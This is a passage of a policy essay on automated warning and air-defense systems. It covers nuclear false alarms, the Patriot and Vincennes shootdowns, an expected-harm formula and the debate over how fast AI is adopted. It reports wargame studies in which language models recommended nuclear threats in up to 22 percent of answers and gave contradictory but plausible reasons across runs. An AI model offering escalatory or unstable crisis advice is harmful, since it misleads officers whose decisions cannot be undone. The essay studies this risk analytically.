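Jensen and colleagues used a simpler design, which makes causes easier to isolate. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models chose from fixed lists of options and gave a short reason. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

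In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of responses and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent. On average, models chose one or the other 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most about eight percentage points.

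The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Each answer came with a reason, so an officer could have received a plausible argument for a nuclear threat and, on asking again, a plausible argument against it. The officer could not have told from either argument how unstable the advice was. The models ran on a setting that makes their output partly random. A military could choose a setting that gives more repeatable answers, but that would not make the answers better.

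Nuclear use was far more common in Payne's games, partly because he counted whole games instead of single answers. The games averaged about 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 27 percent of games would include at least one use, far below the 64 to 86 percent that Payne found. His models also faced an opponent that escalated, and the game had to have a winner. The difference suggests that the design of the exercise strongly affects how often models use nuclear weapons, so neither rate predicts what a model would recommend in a real crisis.

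Neither experiment compared the models with people. An earlier simulation of a US–China crisis did, and Payne reports that its models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Jensen and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the model versions they tested, and that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools might behave differently.

Both experiments tested what models do in a crisis, not whether they can recognize a false alarm. Payne's accident rule came closest, since under it the opponent saw an extreme action without knowing it was unintended. A more direct test would give models and experienced officers the same sensor reports, some from simulated attacks and others from errors like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Researchers would count how many false alarms each group accepted as real and how many simulated attacks each dismissed.

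## Does the danger depend on how many systems there are or on where they sit?

People often measure the spread of automation by the share of workers or firms that use it. By that measure, the systems that failed between 1979 and 2003 hardly counted. NORAD had one set of warning computers, Oko sent its images to one control center, and some 60 Patriot units covered the invasion of Iraq. The cases therefore suggest an argument about position:

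1. A few automated systems can influence decisions that nobody can reverse.
2. People do not always catch these systems' errors.
3. The share of an economy that uses automation is therefore a poor measure of the worst harm that automation can cause.

Some skeptics of the more dramatic forecasts about AI partly agree. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that a system's effects depend greatly on how people design the environment it operates in, so nobody can predict them from its abilities alone.

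### Expected harm

Both number and position appear in a simple formula for the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = positions × decisions per position × error rate × chance that an error is not caught × damage per uncaught error

A position here is a place in an organization where a system's output feeds into a decision. The Patriot shootdowns show that numbers matter even when only a few positions are dangerous. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which would reduce how often a battery had to judge whether a friendly track was a threat. Narrower criteria for classifying a track as a missile would have lowered the error rate, and a working data link would have made errors easier to catch.

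Suppose a million companies each use a program to check invoices, while one warning center uses a program to assess 200 possible missile launches a year. The numbers are invented, although 200 is close to NORAD's annual count of possible threats in the early 1980s.

| | Invoice programs | Warning center |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Decisions per position each year | 1,000 | 200 |
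| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that an error is not caught | 10% | Varies |
| Damage per uncaught error | $100 | $10 trillion |

The invoice programs make ten million errors a year. People miss a million of them, at a cost of $100 million. The warning center produces two false alarms a year, so its expected harm is $20 trillion multiplied by the chance that nobody catches a false alarm in time.

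| Chance that a false alarm is not caught | Average wait for a disaster | Expected harm per year | Larger source of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 years | $20 billion | Warning center, by 200 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 years | $2 billion | Warning center, by 20 times |
| 1 in 200,000 | 100,000 years | $100 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 million years | $2 million | Invoice programs, by 50 times |

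The conclusion reverses if people miss fewer than 1 in 200,000 false alarms. The million ordinary programs then do more harm on average.

The warning center still has the worse worst case. If every invoice program were wrong all year and nobody noticed, the damage would be $100 billion, or 1 percent of what one uncaught false alarm would cost. The invoice programs' damage is also predictable if their errors are independent, since the total will be within a fraction of a percent of $100 million almost every year. The warning center will cause no harm for centuries and then an enormous amount.

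This comparison assumes that small losses simply add up, which is not true of closely connected systems. Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Many small programs connected to one market can together occupy a critical position that none occupies alone.

It is also very hard to tell which row of the table describes a real warning center. NORAD's officers held 999 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983 without a disaster. Even if each conference had been an independent test, this record would rule out only a chance of failure above about 1 in 330, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 200,000 would take about 600,000 successes in a row, or 300,000 years at two false alarms a year.

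### Do the cases support the premises?

Only the two Patriot shootdowns fully support the argument that the danger depends on where automated systems sit. In both, a machine in one of a few positions reported a missile that was not there, the crew accepted the report, and people died. On the Vincennes, the crew misread accurate data from the machine, so the case shows how dangerous the position was but provides less evidence about automation.

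In the nuclear cases the machines were wrong, but commanders did nothing they could not undo. They started bomber engines and sent up fighters and command planes. It is reasonable to infer from how governments designed the process that warning systems can influence a nuclear launch, but no launch has ever confirmed this.

The evidence that people do not always catch errors is also strong for air defense and weaker for nuclear warning. Officers rejected all four false attacks, on 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980 and 26 September 1983. Four successes prove little by themselves, since they are compatible with a failure chance as high as 53 percent. The reason to expect failures in nuclear warning comes from Patriot, the Vincennes and laboratory experiments, where people usually had less time and fewer independent sensors than NORAD's officers.

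The chance of catching an error may also depend on how widely an institution uses automation. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective article on AI, argues that safety-critical fields stay safe because people in them can report, contest and recover from mistakes. If AI weakens those abilities, even modest error rates could do widespread damage. An officer whose sensor display, intelligence summary and maintenance reports all came from the same AI model would have fewer independent reasons to doubt a false alarm, even if the number of warning centers had not changed. If this effect is large, the number of systems and their position need to be considered together.

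### Why did only the air defense cases cause deaths?

The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries killed 293 people, while the false nuclear warnings killed nobody. Air defense would take priority over the warning centers if deaths were the only measure.

That would be a mistake if the possible damage is large enough. The 293 deaths from 1979 to 2003 average about 12 a year. If an accidental nuclear war killed 100 million people (another invented figure), an annual chance of 1 in 8.5 million would produce the same expected number of deaths. The median estimate of Barrett and his colleagues, 0.9 percent a year, is about 77,000 times higher. Their inputs were weak, but even if they overestimated the risk a thousandfold, expected deaths from nuclear warning systems would still have been higher than from the air defense systems in these cases.

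The absence of deaths from the false nuclear warnings is still useful evidence about what makes a position dangerous. Air defense crews had little time and could kill people with a single engagement, while a false nuclear warning had to pass through several levels of command. The deaths occurred where people had the least time and the fewest steps between a report and a shot, and ranking positions only by potential damage would leave out both factors.

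The comparison is somewhat unfair to the air defense crews, because they made their decisions in combat, while nuclear officers received the four false attack warnings in peacetime. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive, and no war followed. This is some evidence that officers can reject false alarms in a crisis, but the warning systems of 1962 were much simpler, and launch on warning was not yet part of the national war plan.

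### Do critical uses spread slowly?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organizations are slow to adopt AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, such as scoring the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

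They see safety as a major reason for the delay, because complex models are hard to test for every condition they will meet. Their example is a program that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

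Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to work reliably in less critical uses before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They also argue that governments can regulate new critical uses as they appear. After the Flash Crash, for example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They prefer audits, monitoring and designs that fail safely to having a person approve every decision, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without scrutiny or the arrangement to be outcompeted by a faster, less safe one. Hawley reached a similar view of nominal human control after studying Patriot.

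The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly excludes military AI, so failures in military systems cannot refute it. But a defender of automated warning might apply its reasoning to military systems, and the cases show where that reasoning would fail.

Adopting a system slowly does not ensure that it is adopted carefully. NORAD's 427M computers took years to enter service and were still poorly suited to the work. Good performance in one setting can also mislead, as Patriot's apparent success in 1991 misled the Army. Similarly, Epic's program failed because its tests did not match the conditions in which doctors would use it.

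Regulation is harder to transfer to the military. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after a crash from which the market recovered, while a government might have no chance to write better rules after a nuclear war. Civilian regulators can also punish companies. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo partly because it lost its license. An army buys its own weapons, trains its own crews and does much of its own testing, and secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking the results. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race is already weakening the safety thresholds that engineers set for defense systems in the nuclear age.

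The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress in AI, disputes the claim that adoption is slow. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and $800 million in Defense Department contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

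Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures are misleading because most tasks in high-risk fields are mundane. Many doctors use AI to transcribe their notes, for example, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

Neither side's figures measure where the systems sit. A military contract, for example, could pay for software that schedules repairs or for software that selects targets. The AI Futures Project suggests that a White House official may have used a chatbot to work out tariff rates for the whole world, which the government denied. If it did happen, a survey of AI use would have recorded only one worker using a chatbot for a few minutes.

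The two camps agree about the most extreme placements. Their joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), says that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, and that AI might still be unsuitable in 2029 for settings that require very high reliability. But a ban on autonomous control would not have applied to NORAD's computers or Oko, which controlled no weapons and only warned people of attacks.

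In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified in *AI as Normal Technology* that slow adoption should make AI's effect on jobs gradual but does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change how they work. A government that installs AI in a warning center can also create a large risk before most of the economy has adopted the technology.

For misuse they recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over defenses that depend on a single chokepoint. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because people can repair the damage. Resilience would help little after a nuclear exchange, so the equivalent protections in nuclear warning, such as independent sensors and separate data lines, have to work before anyone gives a launch order.

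### Are a few positions easier to protect?

If the danger is concentrated in a few places, a government can concentrate its safeguards there. NORAD's separate test facility cost about $16 million, which would come to only $16 for each of the million invoice programs in the example. A single center can also have experienced officers on every shift, several kinds of sensor and regular audits. In the example, the center must catch all but one in 200,000 false alarms to do less harm than the invoice programs, and no company would pay for that level of care over a $100 invoice.

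Few systems sit in dangerous positions, so it is affordable to protect each one. This is the strongest reason to think that a system in such a position need not be dangerous. NORAD's record partly supports it, since officers there practiced daily and could compare several sources. But protection can be affordable and still go unfunded. NORAD did not get the money for separate test computers until after the false alarm of November 1979.

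Testing is also harder when there are few positions. The invoice programs make a billion decisions a year, so their makers could measure even a very small error rate within days if someone checked a sample against the right answers. The warning center makes only 200 decisions a year, none of which involves a real attack.

Patriot fell between these extremes. Sixty units were too many for the Army to give each one an expert crew and a dependable data link, at least in the way it trained and equipped them. Yet each unit could kill an aircraft's crew in seconds. Systems in this position may deserve more attention than they get, because they are dangerous enough to need exceptional care but too numerous to receive it.

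### The decisions nobody recorded

Historians know about these cases because something went wrong and somebody investigated. Nobody ordered an inquiry when an Aegis crew correctly recognized an airliner. The radio challenges that American ships issued to other aircraft in the weeks before Flight 655 are recorded mainly as a total in Fogarty's report. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, on the same grounds. Its entries come from news reports, so it includes only failures that journalists chose to cover.

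Correct decisions missing from the record make the machines look less reliable than they were, while missing false alarms make them look more reliable. Secrecy has hidden some false alarms. The public did not learn of the one on 28 May 1980, for example, until the National Security Archive published a memorandum about it in 2012.

In six of the famous cases, a machine reported an attack or missile that wasn't real, and people accepted the report in two of them. That one-third rate exaggerates how often people miss such errors, because errors that kill people are much harder to hide than errors that someone catches.

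This bias weakens the formula more than it weakens the premises. One well-documented shootdown is enough to show that people do not always catch a machine's errors. Estimating how often people miss these errors requires a count of all of them, including the harmless ones, and no military has published such a count.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends that governments require reports of harmful AI incidents. For warning and air defense, a useful log would also include alarms that crews dismissed, what they could see at the time, and what each detected object turned out to be. Even fatal engagements, such as the F-18 shootdown, have lacked such a record.
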